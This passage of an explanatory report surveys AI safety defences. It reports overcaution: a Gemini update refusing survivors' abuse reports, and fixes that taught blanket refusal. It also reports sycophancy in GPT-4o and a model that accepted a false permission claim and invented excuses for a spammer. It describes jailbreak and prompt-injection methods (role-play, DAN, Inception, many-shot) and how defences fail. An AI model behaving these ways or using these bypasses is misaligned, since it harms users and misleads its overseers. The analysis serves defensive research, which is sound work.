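In the main experiment, the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and worked in simulated banking, travel, office and chat software. Each configuration had 40 harmless runs and 240 containing an attack. In the table, an outward action is any use of a tool that can change something, such as sending a message or editing a file.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Attacked runs with an outward action | Tokens used (undefended = 1) |
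|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 13.3% | 80.0% | 53.9% | 1.00 |
| Two defences | 0.4% | 77.5% | 47.9% | 0.60 |
| Four defences | 0.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 3.14 |

The two-defence stack puts markers around outside content and restricts the agent's tools. The four-defence stack marks outside text in a different way, neutralises suspicious passages, checks proposed actions and removes text that looks like a command. The number of successful attacks differs by only one out of 240, but the two-defence stack completes 31 of 40 harmless tasks and the four-defence stack completes 2.

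This collapse is larger than the defences' separate effects would produce together. On their own, the four defences let the agent complete 67.5%, 72.5%, 57.5% and 72.5% of harmless tasks. If they had caused failures independently, the agent would have completed about 40% with all four in place. Without the last defence, which removes command-like text, the agent completed 57.5% of tasks and 0.4% of attacks got through. Adding that defence stopped one more attack but made the agent fail 21 of the 23 tasks it could still do.

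Layers can also help each other. Under attack, the agent with the two-defence stack still completed 75% of its users' tasks, compared with 48.3% and 52.9% with either defence alone. Pairs that combined a text defence with a control on actions let through 1.7% of attacks on average, while pairs of text defences let through 7.1%. That fits the earlier finding that layers built on different mechanisms miss different attacks, although the two groups also contained different defences.

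The size of the collapse depended on the model. Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 47.5% and 50% of harmless tasks with the same four-defence stack, compared with 62.5% and 67.5% with the two-defence stack. A developer using either model with four defences would have found the agent mediocre rather than useless.

### Why a broken agent looks secure

A hidden instruction can only do damage if the agent acts on it. An agent that fails before it sends a message or edits a file will resist every attack of this kind, but it will also be unable to do those tasks for users. In the 240 attacked runs, the agent with four defences never took an outward action, so its perfect score gives almost no information about whether the defences can recognise an attack.

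Dividing successful attacks by runs with an outward action gives a fairer comparison. For the undefended agent, the result is 13.3 / 53.9, or about one in four. For the two-defence stack it is less than one in a hundred, which is good evidence of protection. The ratio can't be calculated for the four-defence stack because none of its runs had an outward action.

Chen and colleagues then wrote attacks for each complete stack, based on its defences and their order. Each stack failed in 8 of 100 runs. The larger stack had taken no outward action under the standard attacks, but it took some in 39% of these runs, compared with 31% for the smaller stack. An automated search with up to five attempts per task also defeated each stack on one task out of ten. The samples are small and the attacks differed between stacks, so the results can't establish that the two are equally secure. But there is no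 sign in them that the larger stack, which completed fewer tasks, was any more secure.

### What goes wrong between layers

To find out why the four-defence stack failed on harmless tasks, three of the researchers compared its 38 failed runs with runs of the same tasks under fewer defences. One defence alone caused the same failure in only 6 cases. In 18, the failure appeared only when the defences' restrictions combined, and in 12, one defence had changed or removed something that another needed. The remaining 2 were unclear. The most common symptom was a malformed tool call, which the software couldn't carry out.

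Chen and colleagues identified three underlying causes and traced examples on another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The first cause is lost information. In one example, a user asked the agent to post an exact message, beginning "Hi, can everybody write me", to the chat channel with the most members. A defence that paraphrases text to disrupt hidden commands changed this to "Hi, could everyone send me". The agent and the defence that checks its actions both worked from the paraphrase, so the check couldn't detect the change. The message went to the right channel, but the task failed because the wording was wrong. Giving both components the original request fixed the problem.

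Defences can also interfere with each other when they run in the wrong order. One defence adds eight-character markers to outside text, and another removes commands but skips any text shorter than eight characters. In one task, an agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. When the markers were added first, they lengthened the title from 7 characters to 23, so the cleaner no longer skipped it. The cleaner treated "Help" as an instruction and deleted it, and the agent wrote only "me" in the second file. When the cleaner ran first, the agent copied the whole title in all four attempts.

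The third cause is a defence that intervenes too broadly. The same marking defence also altered file numbers. When the agent tried to open file 3, it passed on the number with the marker attached, and the file system found no such file. Exempting file numbers from marking solved the problem. An attacker can do little with a bare number, so this exemption probably does not weaken security.

### Repairing the handovers

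These faults lie in how the defences pass information to each other, so it should be possible to fix them without removing any defence. Chen and colleagues changed the four-defence stack so that cleaned text kept a record of its source. The share of harmless tasks completed rose from 5% to 35%, and still none of the 240 standard attacks succeeded. That is close to the 40% expected if the four defences didn't interfere with each other, so this repair alone may have removed most of the interference. The remaining failures on harmless tasks look like the ordinary result of using four imperfect defences, and the two-defence stack is still a much better choice.

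The repaired agent took an outward action in 12.5% of attacked runs, or about 30. If attacks had succeeded in a quarter of those, as they did without defences, there would have been seven or eight successes. The absence of successful attacks is therefore better evidence of security than it was before the repair.

Chen and colleagues also turned their findings into 11 rules. These include keeping the user's original request available wherever a component makes a decision, protecting identifiers from rewriting, and checking whether one defence's changes affect another's thresholds. They then had OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, repair six two-defence stacks that they had not used to derive the rules.

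| What Codex received | Harmless tasks completed | Users' tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks before repair | 66.7% | 60.1% |
| Source code only | 85.4% | 71.9% |
| Source code and earlier repair cases | 91.7% | 78.8% |
| Source code and the 11 rules | 100.0% | 87.2% |

Without the rules or earlier cases, Codex damaged a working stack, cutting the share of harmless tasks it completed from 100% to 71.4%. The rules evidently helped, but each stack had only eight harmless tasks, and some of the individual defences had appeared in the earlier cases. No attack succeeded even before the repairs, so the test could hardly show whether the repairs made the stacks more secure. It's also easier to repair a pair than a stack of four or more. All the tasks ran in simulated software, with no real money at risk.

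### Four defences on an agent's memory

Stacking defences sometimes does very little damage. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences against planted memories, which are false information that an attacker gets an agent to store and later treat as fact. One looks for suspicious phrases, one checks where a message came from, and one asks a language model whether the message looks like an attack. The fourth, a reranker, judges stored memories when the agent retrieves them to answer a question. Bhowmik ran each defence alone and all four together on five long conversations, with 255 questions and three repetitions. None of the runs included an attack.

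The language-model check increased token use by 1.5%, the reranker by 3.0%, and the full stack by 4.5%, the sum of the two. The first two defences added no tokens because they don't call a model. Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy in any configuration, but could have missed a small one because the uncertainty was two to five percentage points.

The result provides little evidence about interference, because the defences rarely intervened. The phrase filter and the origin check blocked nothing, and the origin check couldn't have, since the conversations don't record where messages came from. The language-model check blocked 3 of 750 messages in each repetition. Measuring accuracy also missed some of the harm, because most of the reranker's errors didn't change the answer. On its own, the reranker withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and a review of 50 of the memories it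 had dropped found good reason to drop only 2.

Bhowmik had wrapped the defences around one another, with the memory store in the middle. Before the reported runs, the reranker failed on every question because its code needed direct access to the store and another defence was in between. The error was obvious because the program crashed. Earlier code, however, had treated a failed check as approval, so a defence could stop working without anyone noticing. If the reranker had failed that way, the stack would have appeared accurate, with little overhead, even though one of its four layers was missing.

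### Defences that change the same weights

Layers inside the model can interfere too. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, applied pairs of defences in sequence to six open models with up to about 8 billion weights. Two of the defences targeted harmful answers, two private information and two stereotypes. If the first defence lowers a risk from *r*₀ to *r*₁ and the second leaves it at *r*₂, the share of the first improvement that the second undoes is

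(*r*₂ − *r*₁) / (*r*₀ − *r*₁).

On a small Llama model, for example, an update that removed private information raised attack success from 46.7% to 51.0%, undoing 23% of the gain from earlier safety training. After a different kind of safety training, the same update lowered attack success from 29.5% to 25.9%.

In 57 of 144 ordered pairs, the second defence improved its own target while the risk targeted by the first defence rose. This count is weak evidence of interference because some of the rises were tiny, Meng and colleagues trained each combination only once, and chance alone would make the first risk rise about half the time. There is stronger evidence that adversarial safety training, which trains a model on deliberately disturbed inputs, interferes with an earlier defence against stereotypes. It undid between 19% and 72% of the earlier improvement in all 12 cases.

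When training a model on a second defence, Meng and colleagues penalised changes that worked against the first. In six pairs of conflicting defences, this prevented nearly all the loss of the first defence's protection and kept at least 96.9% of the second's benefit.

### Layers from different companies

In all these experiments, one team had access to every layer. In a commercial product, one company may train the model, another host it, a third supply a classifier and a fourth write the system prompt. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), point out that each company can usually see and control only its own part. An audit of the model leaves out the layers that other companies add later, and auditing the finished product may catch a failure without showing which combination of components caused it.

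Their paper gives a plausible example, though it contains no experiment. After a stressful day, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a third-party service classifies the combination as a mental health crisis. Another company's model then writes a crisis response, and the remark leads to a formal report.

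A company may not be able to tell whether a safety layer it bought is doing anything. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separated a guardrail's refusals from those of the model behind it. In one test that put requests inside images, 91 of 100 responses were refusals, but the text-only guardrail produced none of them because it couldn't read the images. If the supplier later made the model less likely to refuse, the company would lose that protection even though the guardrail hadn't changed.

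In May 2025, an update to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caused the opposite problem. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* reported that Jack Darcy, an Australian developer, had built apps that helped survivors of sexual violence record what had happened and turn it into structured reports. Google's settings let developers permit such material, but after the update the model refused it anyway, and some users were refused partway through telling their story. The model refused even with all of the product's own safety filters disabled, according to *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, a post on Google's developer forum.

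Other developers complained that Google had replaced an earlier version of the model without notice, so their prompts and tests now ran on a different model. Google confirmed that it knew of the report but had not explained the cause when Techzine wrote about it, so it isn't clear which layer had changed. Either way, nobody could run the neighbour test, because Darcy had no warning of the new model and Google could not realistically try each update in every customer's app.

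### The "safety polypharmacy" hypothesis

Doctors use the word polypharmacy for taking many medicines at once, which raises the risk that some of them will interact badly. *The Polypharmacy Hypothesis* (2026), by the research group Failure-First, proposes that AI safety measures carry the same risk. Beyond some number of measures, *N*\*, each new one would create more vulnerability than it removes. The group says it has not tested this, and proposes an experiment that would cost about $54.

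The paper's examples only weakly support its claim. In one, training teaches a model to add disclaimers to harmful answers, and a filter then misclassifies the disclaimers as caution. That could well happen, but the group acknowledges that the small models that graded its tests made serious errors. In another, models comply more often when they have to answer in a strict format, but training a model to follow formats isn't a safety measure.

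In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Failure-First also misreports its only outside evidence, Fukui (2026). Fukui found a harmful effect in Japanese, though not in every model, from giving a set of safety instructions to more of the agents in a simulated group. Failure-First attributes this effect to adding a second safety measure on top of the instructions. Fukui did test a second measure separately and found that it backfired.

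The experiments by Chen and colleagues are better evidence that an extra layer can make a system less secure. When they added the command-removing cleaner to the two-defence stack, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.4% to 3.3%, because the cleaner could delete the markers around outside content. After they changed the software to preserve the markers, no attacks succeeded, even with all three defences in place. The harm came from a particular fault in how two layers interacted, which is some evidence against a fixed limit on the number of layers.

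## What happened to jailbreaks after they were patched

Developers have been patching jailbreaks since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A particular prompt usually stops working eventually, but the kind of weakness it exploited often lasts much longer, so patching looks more successful when measured by prompts blocked than by kinds of weakness removed.

### Role-play and fiction

In the first widely shared jailbreaks, users asked the model to play a character who had no rules. The best known was DAN, short for "do anything now". Developers trained their models to refuse the popular versions, and users rewrote the prompts. Role-play jailbreaks are hard to patch because they exploit an ability that users want. A chatbot that can write a villain's lines has learned to produce text it would not produce as itself, and training has to teach it where to stop.

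*Do Anything Now*, a study by Shen and colleagues, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them obtained forbidden answers about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been publicly online for more than 240 days. These five were the most successful prompts in the collection, so they show how long a patch could take but not how long a typical jailbreak survived. The study also found 28 accounts whose owners had kept improving their prompts for over 100 days.

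Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, later tested a range of commercial chatbots and found that DAN succeeded less often than before. Storytelling prompts still worked particularly well, and every product was vulnerable to at least one kind of jailbreak. One app was still vulnerable to a known technique for extracting a model's training data, so a fix at one company evidently does not protect other companies' products.

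Storytelling and DAN both rely on fiction, so developers had apparently taught their models to recognise one sort of story without fixing the underlying weakness. Penn Today reports that Wharton researchers held 126,000 conversations with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that basic persuasion techniques could still get past the models' protections. All three are small models, and larger versions may resist better.

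### A jailbreak marked "resolved"

In March 2025 the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which helps companies deal with reported software vulnerabilities, began notifying AI developers about two jailbreaks. The first, which the researcher David Kuszmar had reported under the name Inception, used fictional scenarios. According to the center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), Inception worked on chatbots from eight companies with almost the same wording. The center considered each jailbreak low-severity on its own, but thought that a weakness shared by so many products raised the risk.

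In a note published that April, the center wrote that various companies had altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks. But its list of responses has no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X, and gives their status as unknown. DeepSeek replied that the issue was a traditional jailbreak and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture.

Kuszmar's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) described several such weaknesses to a wider audience in July 2026 and called for slower deployment and more research. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report from 5 December, Claude had been vulnerable to two of Kuszmar's seven jailbreaks, and Anthropic had marked both reports as resolved. Kuszmar tried Inception again a few days before Anthropic's stock market launch in November, about 20 months after the center had first notified the company, and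 exactly the same prompts worked.

This is one researcher's account of a retest, so it should carry limited weight. "Resolved" may have meant only that someone closed the ticket. Researchers and companies also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. For example, Anthropic disputed a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 soon after the model's launch (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*).

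If the account is right, though, this case is worse than DAN, because nobody had to reword anything. Either Anthropic never fixed the weakness, or it did and a later model lost the fix. Software teams guard against losing a fix with regression tests, in which they save the input that caused a fault and run it again before every release. Rerunning Kuszmar's prompts would have exposed the problem in either case and taken only a few model calls. Kuszmar argues that even the most basic blocklist would have stopped them. That is probably true of those exact words, but a blocklist would not stop a reworded version.

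### How longer contexts reopened a weakness

Sometimes a patch keeps working on the inputs developers had in mind, but the product starts accepting new kinds. At the beginning of 2023, a typical model could take in about 4,000 tokens at once. A year later, some could take in a million. Safety training had mostly used short conversations, and it seemed to work on those.

Unit 42 lists long context windows among the things that make models vulnerable to jailbreaks, citing a discovery by Anthropic. Anthropic's 2024 paper *Many-shot Jailbreaking* found that a long series of examples in the prompt could make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests, even though a short series had no such effect. Learning from examples in their context is one of models' most useful abilities, but it also let them learn bad behaviour.

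The researchers found that the effect of adding examples followed a power law, roughly

−log *P*(*n*) ≈ *C* · *n*^(−*α*),

where *P*(*n*) is the probability of the harmful answer after *n* examples. As *n* grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the harmful answer becomes nearly certain. Ordinary safety training raised *C* but did not make *α* any smaller. The model started from a safer position and then gave way at the same rate.

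If training multiplies *C* by *k*, an attacker therefore needs *k*^(1/*α*) times as many examples to break the patched model. Suppose *α* is 0.5, each example takes 100 tokens, and 40 examples were enough to break the unpatched model. Those examples just fit into a 4,000-token window. If training triples *C*, the attacker needs nine times as many examples, or 36,000 tokens. They don't fit into the old window, so the patch looks complete, but they take up less than 4% of a million-token window.

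The patch in this example had not changed. The limit on input length had been helping to block jailbreaks, but nobody had introduced it as a safety layer, so nobody was likely to test what would happen without it. Unlike drift in long conversations, this weakness does harm only when someone exploits it.

Anthropic noted that a shorter context window would prevent the attack entirely, but it did not want to take long inputs away from other users. More fine-tuning only delayed the jailbreak. Checking and modifying prompts before they reached the model worked much better, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. The model itself remained vulnerable because the attack relies on its ability to learn from examples, which developers want to keep.

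### Ten minutes and seven hours

To find out whether recurring weaknesses are getting harder to exploit, someone has to attack successive systems and record the effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes such tests by a government team of expert attackers who work with the leading companies. The team found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

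The effort varied enormously. The table shows how long the Institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak in four comparisons.

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| The same model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
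| Open weights and well-defended closed weights | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The first row is the encouraging one, with time rising about 40-fold between models released in 2024 and 2025. Once jailbroken, the later system also complied with fewer harmful requests, 89% compared with 98% for the earlier one. Davies (2025), a member of the Institute's team, calls time a "pretty rough" measure in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* but treats the progress as real.

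Part of the difference is that the tester of the earlier system found and applied a weakness that was already public, while the tester of the later one had to invent a complex new attack. The later system's developer had closed the publicly known route, which is an achievement, but the seven hours measure how long it took to discover a jailbreak. Using one that somebody else has discovered takes much less time.

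If a jailbreak takes *D* hours to discover and *u* hours to use, and *N* people use it before the developer patches it, the average cost per person is

*D*/*N* + *u*.

With *D* = 7 and only one user, discovery takes seven hours. If the jailbreak spreads to 100 people before developers patch it, discovery time averages about four minutes per person, and the system is again about as quick to attack as its predecessor. The gain in the first row therefore depends on jailbreaks staying private or developers patching them quickly.

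The third row concerns a single model, whose developers had put extra monitoring around biological misuse and much less around everything else. The Institute suggests that categories with fewer harmless uses may also be easier to defend, since the defences interfere with fewer legitimate requests. Whether a model appears robust can therefore depend on which requests the testers tried.

The Institute found little sign that models resist jailbreaks better as they become more capable. It compared models' scores on a set of hard science questions with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and the scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands a language or encoding that the weaker model monitoring it doesn't. The Institute attributes most of the improvement in resistance to the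 money and effort that companies put into defences.

Later results suggest that the best-defended systems have kept getting harder to jailbreak. Testers spent roughly 1,700 hours on the latest of the Anthropic classifier designs described earlier without finding a universal jailbreak. That total combines the work of many people, so it can't be compared directly with one expert's seven hours, but it is hard to explain if defences haven't improved.

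### Retraining on a few examples

If jailbreaks are hard to find but easy to copy, a developer gains most by patching them before they spread. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues studied how well this can work. Their defender sees one or a few examples of a new jailbreak, has a language model generate many similar ones, and updates the defences using the enlarged set.

The best of the five methods tested fine-tuned a classifier that screened incoming requests. Given just one example of each jailbreak strategy, it cut the success rate of attacks using those strategies by a factor of more than 240, and of variants that the defender hadn't seen by a factor of more than 15.

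Both results are impressive for a single example, and the gap between them is large. If a jailbreak and its variants originally succeed 48% of the time, a patch that matches those two factors would reduce the success rate to 0.2% for the original and 3.2% for the variants. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 30 times would then have about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once with the original (1 − 0.998³⁰) and about a 62% chance with variants (1 − 0.968³⁰). The patch is still valuable, because 30 suspicious attempts give the developer time to notice and suspend the account. Without that monitoring, a patient attacker would probably get through.

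The success rate of variants is therefore a better indicator of how long a patch will last, but Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 patch does not include it.

Rapid response also works only for jailbreaks the developer knows about. Developers learn of many from published prompts and bug reports, but an attacker who keeps a discovery private may go unnoticed for a long time. Defences that look strong against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers adapted, and Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve.

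### What real attackers did

Most of this evidence comes from researchers who were paid, or at least keen, to find difficult attacks. Real attackers have often succeeded with simple ones. In August 2026, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a report from the network company Cisco's security research group, Talos, examined logs of prompts that criminals and other hackers had left on machines where they ran AI tools. It found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate disguises. Most of the time the user simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. This happened across models and platforms.

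The safeguards did little even when they were triggered. After a refusal, one person switched to an uncensored model, which finished the job. Another wanted software to flood websites with traffic and said it was for testing a home network. The model voiced suspicion and objected repeatedly, but only after it had provided the basic tool. By then the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

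In a third case, an AI system helped someone send bulk e-mail to millions of old addresses. It objected at first that the recipients had never signed up, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the user claimed that the recipients were former customers, the model accepted this without evidence, withdrew its objection and made up an innocent explanation for dataset names that pointed to other companies.

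A false claim of permission exploits a different kind of weakness than a role-play prompt does. Its wording gives a classifier nothing unusual to detect, since a genuine security tester would write the same sentence. Further refusal training would mostly teach the model to reject honest testers' claims as well. The missing information is who owns the equipment, which the model can't learn from more example conversations.

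The user's skill still limited the damage. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a hacker, probably not an advanced programmer, who used AI to exploit a publicly known flaw. The hacker scanned 9,180 machines and took passwords and source code from 54 systems. Cisco's Biasini told Axios that companies should monitor AI agents on their networks and set traps for them rather than trust model guardrails.

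Talos's evidence is biased because it comes from people careless enough to leave their logs where others could find them, and someone whom a model refused at once may have left little to find. It therefore can't give a success rate for attackers in general. It also concerns software and spam, and the Institute's measurements suggest that the same people would have had a much harder time getting help with pathogens. In the software cases, though, attackers often needed only one false sentence to get a model's help.

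### Why software patches last longer

The terms "patch" and "vulnerability" come from software, where a fix can be permanent. Suppose a program copies a user's name into a space with room for 100 characters without checking its length. A longer name overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which an attacker can exploit. If a programmer adds a check that rejects names longer than 100 characters, no name can trigger that fault, and a reviewer can confirm this by reading a few lines of code.

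Patching a jailbreak by fine-tuning makes the model more likely to refuse the training examples and inputs that resemble them, but nobody can tell from the weights how far the effect extends to those similar inputs. Developers can only test a sample of attempts, and even a perfect result covers only attempts like those in the sample.

Software repairs go wrong too. The first fix for the Log4Shell vulnerability was incomplete, and the maintainers had to release another within days. But the second release removed the feature responsible, which let the software look up and act on references hidden in the text it was recording. Few programs needed that feature, so removing it caused little disruption.

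Developers can rarely remove the ability a jailbreak exploits without making the model less useful. Willison (2026) quotes a defence of the prompts in the Fable 5 case, which argues that they worked because they were ordinary defensive requests. On this view, removing the ability they relied on would make the model worse at fixing bugs. Removing the ability to write fiction or learn from examples would also make a model less useful. DeepSeek's reply to the CERT Coordination Center was right in this sense that a jailbreak is not an ordinary vulnerability, but it is still a real problem, and a harder one to repair.

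### Endless repair or a rising price

Some researchers conclude that patching known attacks will never be enough. In *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, the independent researcher Jasmine Cui argues that training against known attacks gives a model a list of things it shouldn't do, and "no list is exhaustive". This applies even when developers use AI to lengthen the list, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, a model that looks for weaknesses in other models. Jailbreaks that use fiction are the clearest support for Cui's view. They worked in 2022, on eight companies' chatbots in 2025, and, by Kuszmar's account, still worked on Claude in November 2026.

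On the other reading, all of this is true, but what matters is how much effort an attack takes. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break is worth having, even if every safeguard can be broken. Cui's argument shows that the list will always have gaps, but not that the gaps will stay equally easy to find. The *Rapid Response* results show that each entry also covers attacks beyond the one it was added for.

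For biological misuse, the second reading seems better supported. Few people have both the skill to find a new universal jailbreak and the wish to use it, and each extra hour they need gives monitoring another chance to catch them. For everyday misuse of software, the logs Talos found look much more like endless repair, although many of the models' users had not yet done anything that forced a developer to make a fix. A developer who quotes the rise from ten minutes to seven hours as evidence about its whole product is generalising from the category it defends best.

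Jailbreaking could become easier again in two ways. Attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks, as OpenAI has, and expert hours would then no longer be the right measure of difficulty. They can also skip the best-defended model if a less protected one will do, as the person who switched to an uncensored model realised. The Institute points out that developers can't patch open-weight models once people have downloaded them, and that anyone can cheaply remove the models' refusals.

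The Institute therefore claims only that safeguards on the strongest models create what it calls an adaptation buffer, a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability before it becomes cheap and widely available. In late 2025 it estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, even a perfect patch on a closed model would hold back a capability for less than a year, and the patch's value would depend on what hospitals, software companies and governments did in the meantime.

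## Fixes that remove the cause of a failure

A failure can have four main causes. Training may have rewarded the wrong thing, or taught the model something it should not know. The product's design may let untrusted text trigger actions, or the system may lack a fact it needs, such as who is asking.

### Correcting the reward

The best-documented reward failure is the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI watched the reactions for two days and changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

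OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The company's second, more specific explanation was that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

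Invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up to this. Suppose the reward is a weighted average of a primary signal and user ratings. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 with users, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w*, training favours flattery when

0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w*,

which means when *w* is above about 0.29. If *w* starts at zero and two changes each add 0.15, either one alone leaves the candid answer ahead. Together they bring *w* to 0.30, and the flattering answer wins.

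OpenAI's tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company released the model. The user trial was unlikely to catch the sycophancy because it mostly measured whether people liked the answers, which the new reward also measured.

The prompt change was a patch, whereas the rollback removed the cause by discarding the weights that the faulty reward had shaped, along with anything the update had improved. The rollback was quick only because the old model still existed, and it didn't solve the problem of how to train the next one. To address that, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to letting behavioural problems block a launch, even when user trials look good.

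OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment to confirm it. To test it directly, OpenAI could repeat the training without the ratings signal, change nothing else, and compare the two models with no corrective line in the prompt. It published more evidence about the cause of the creature words, where it audited the reward before removing it. Flattery also has causes other than OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings. Willison quotes a 2026 finding by Anthropic that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, rising to 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality.

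### Letting AI agents search for a training fix

Finding a better training method usually takes researchers many slow experiments. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to fix ten failures in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw the scores and tried again.

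Each failure had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 1% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 54% but a geometric mean of only 19%, so a method must improve on every benchmark to score well.

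The gains extended beyond the training cases. On a further benchmark withheld from the agents, the top method beat the original model for all ten failures. It also did better in nearly all of the automated audits, in which another model generated new scenarios and tested them for up to five turns. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also beat proposals from 28 experienced researchers, though the researchers could not revise them after seeing results.

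This breadth depended on using several benchmarks. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents optimise a single test of resistance to hidden instructions, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test. It closed only 2% on one related test and made the model worse on another (−12%). Three teams that each worked on one jailbreak benchmark also made almost no average gain on the others. Some of their methods had simply taught the model to refuse. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for false refusals closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed, so a developer who looked only at the jailbreak score would have chosen methods that fail the check.

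There was also a cost. The models' ability to follow instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, so the study's safeguard against lost abilities let it through. But ten falls out of ten would happen only about once in a thousand times if rises and falls were equally likely. (Some of the ten shared a starting model, so the true odds are less extreme.)

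It is debatable whether these methods removed a cause, because they retrained a finished model without changing the original data or reward, much as refusal training does. Success on unseen tests suggests a deeper change than memorised refusals, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not check whether the gains last through extensive later training on other tasks, after which refusal training often fails.

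The approach also works only on failures that somebody can already measure. A new or rare failure has no benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that people and AI agents may both miss systematic errors in research whose results are hard to judge, and that a developer could become confident in a fix that doesn't work.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

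Training a model to refuse questions about pathogens leaves its knowledge of pathogens in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from acquiring that knowledge. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, then used a small classifier to check whether those documents were about the unwanted subject. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. Using the classifier in the final phase roughly halved the removals there. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

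The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. They did no better than chance on questions about biological threats that were shown without answer options. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing protections added after training.

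Those existing protections include unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous material and preserves it on everything else. It looks successful when someone only asks the model questions, but O'Brien and colleagues found that it quickly stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text. They also cite many earlier methods that a few hundred steps of retraining could undo. The knowledge had evidently remained in the model, so the most informative test of this kind of fix is to try to bring the knowledge back and see how much training it takes.

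| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Resists | Resists |
| Further training on harmless text | Resists | Fails quickly |
| Deliberate retraining on dangerous subjects | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Resists |
| Retraining, with the answer in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

Filtering fails when the prompt supplies the information, because a filtered model can still use what it reads. If it has a search tool, it can find a paper and explain it. Circuit breaking prevented this failure, so the two methods complement each other, but the combination failed when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the information.

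Ten thousand steps of retraining is also not a great obstacle in absolute terms, since it took about 17 hours on two specialised processors. Good data may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues used a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, which came from a project that had cost over $200,000, and actual dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble.

Filtering training data seems to remove facts much better than habits. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found that the models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to attempt a harmful request. If that is right, filtering could make a model ignorant of virology but couldn't stop it from flattering people. O'Brien and colleagues also used small models and multiple-choice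 questions, and a more capable model might work out some of what the filter had removed.

### Separating instructions from data

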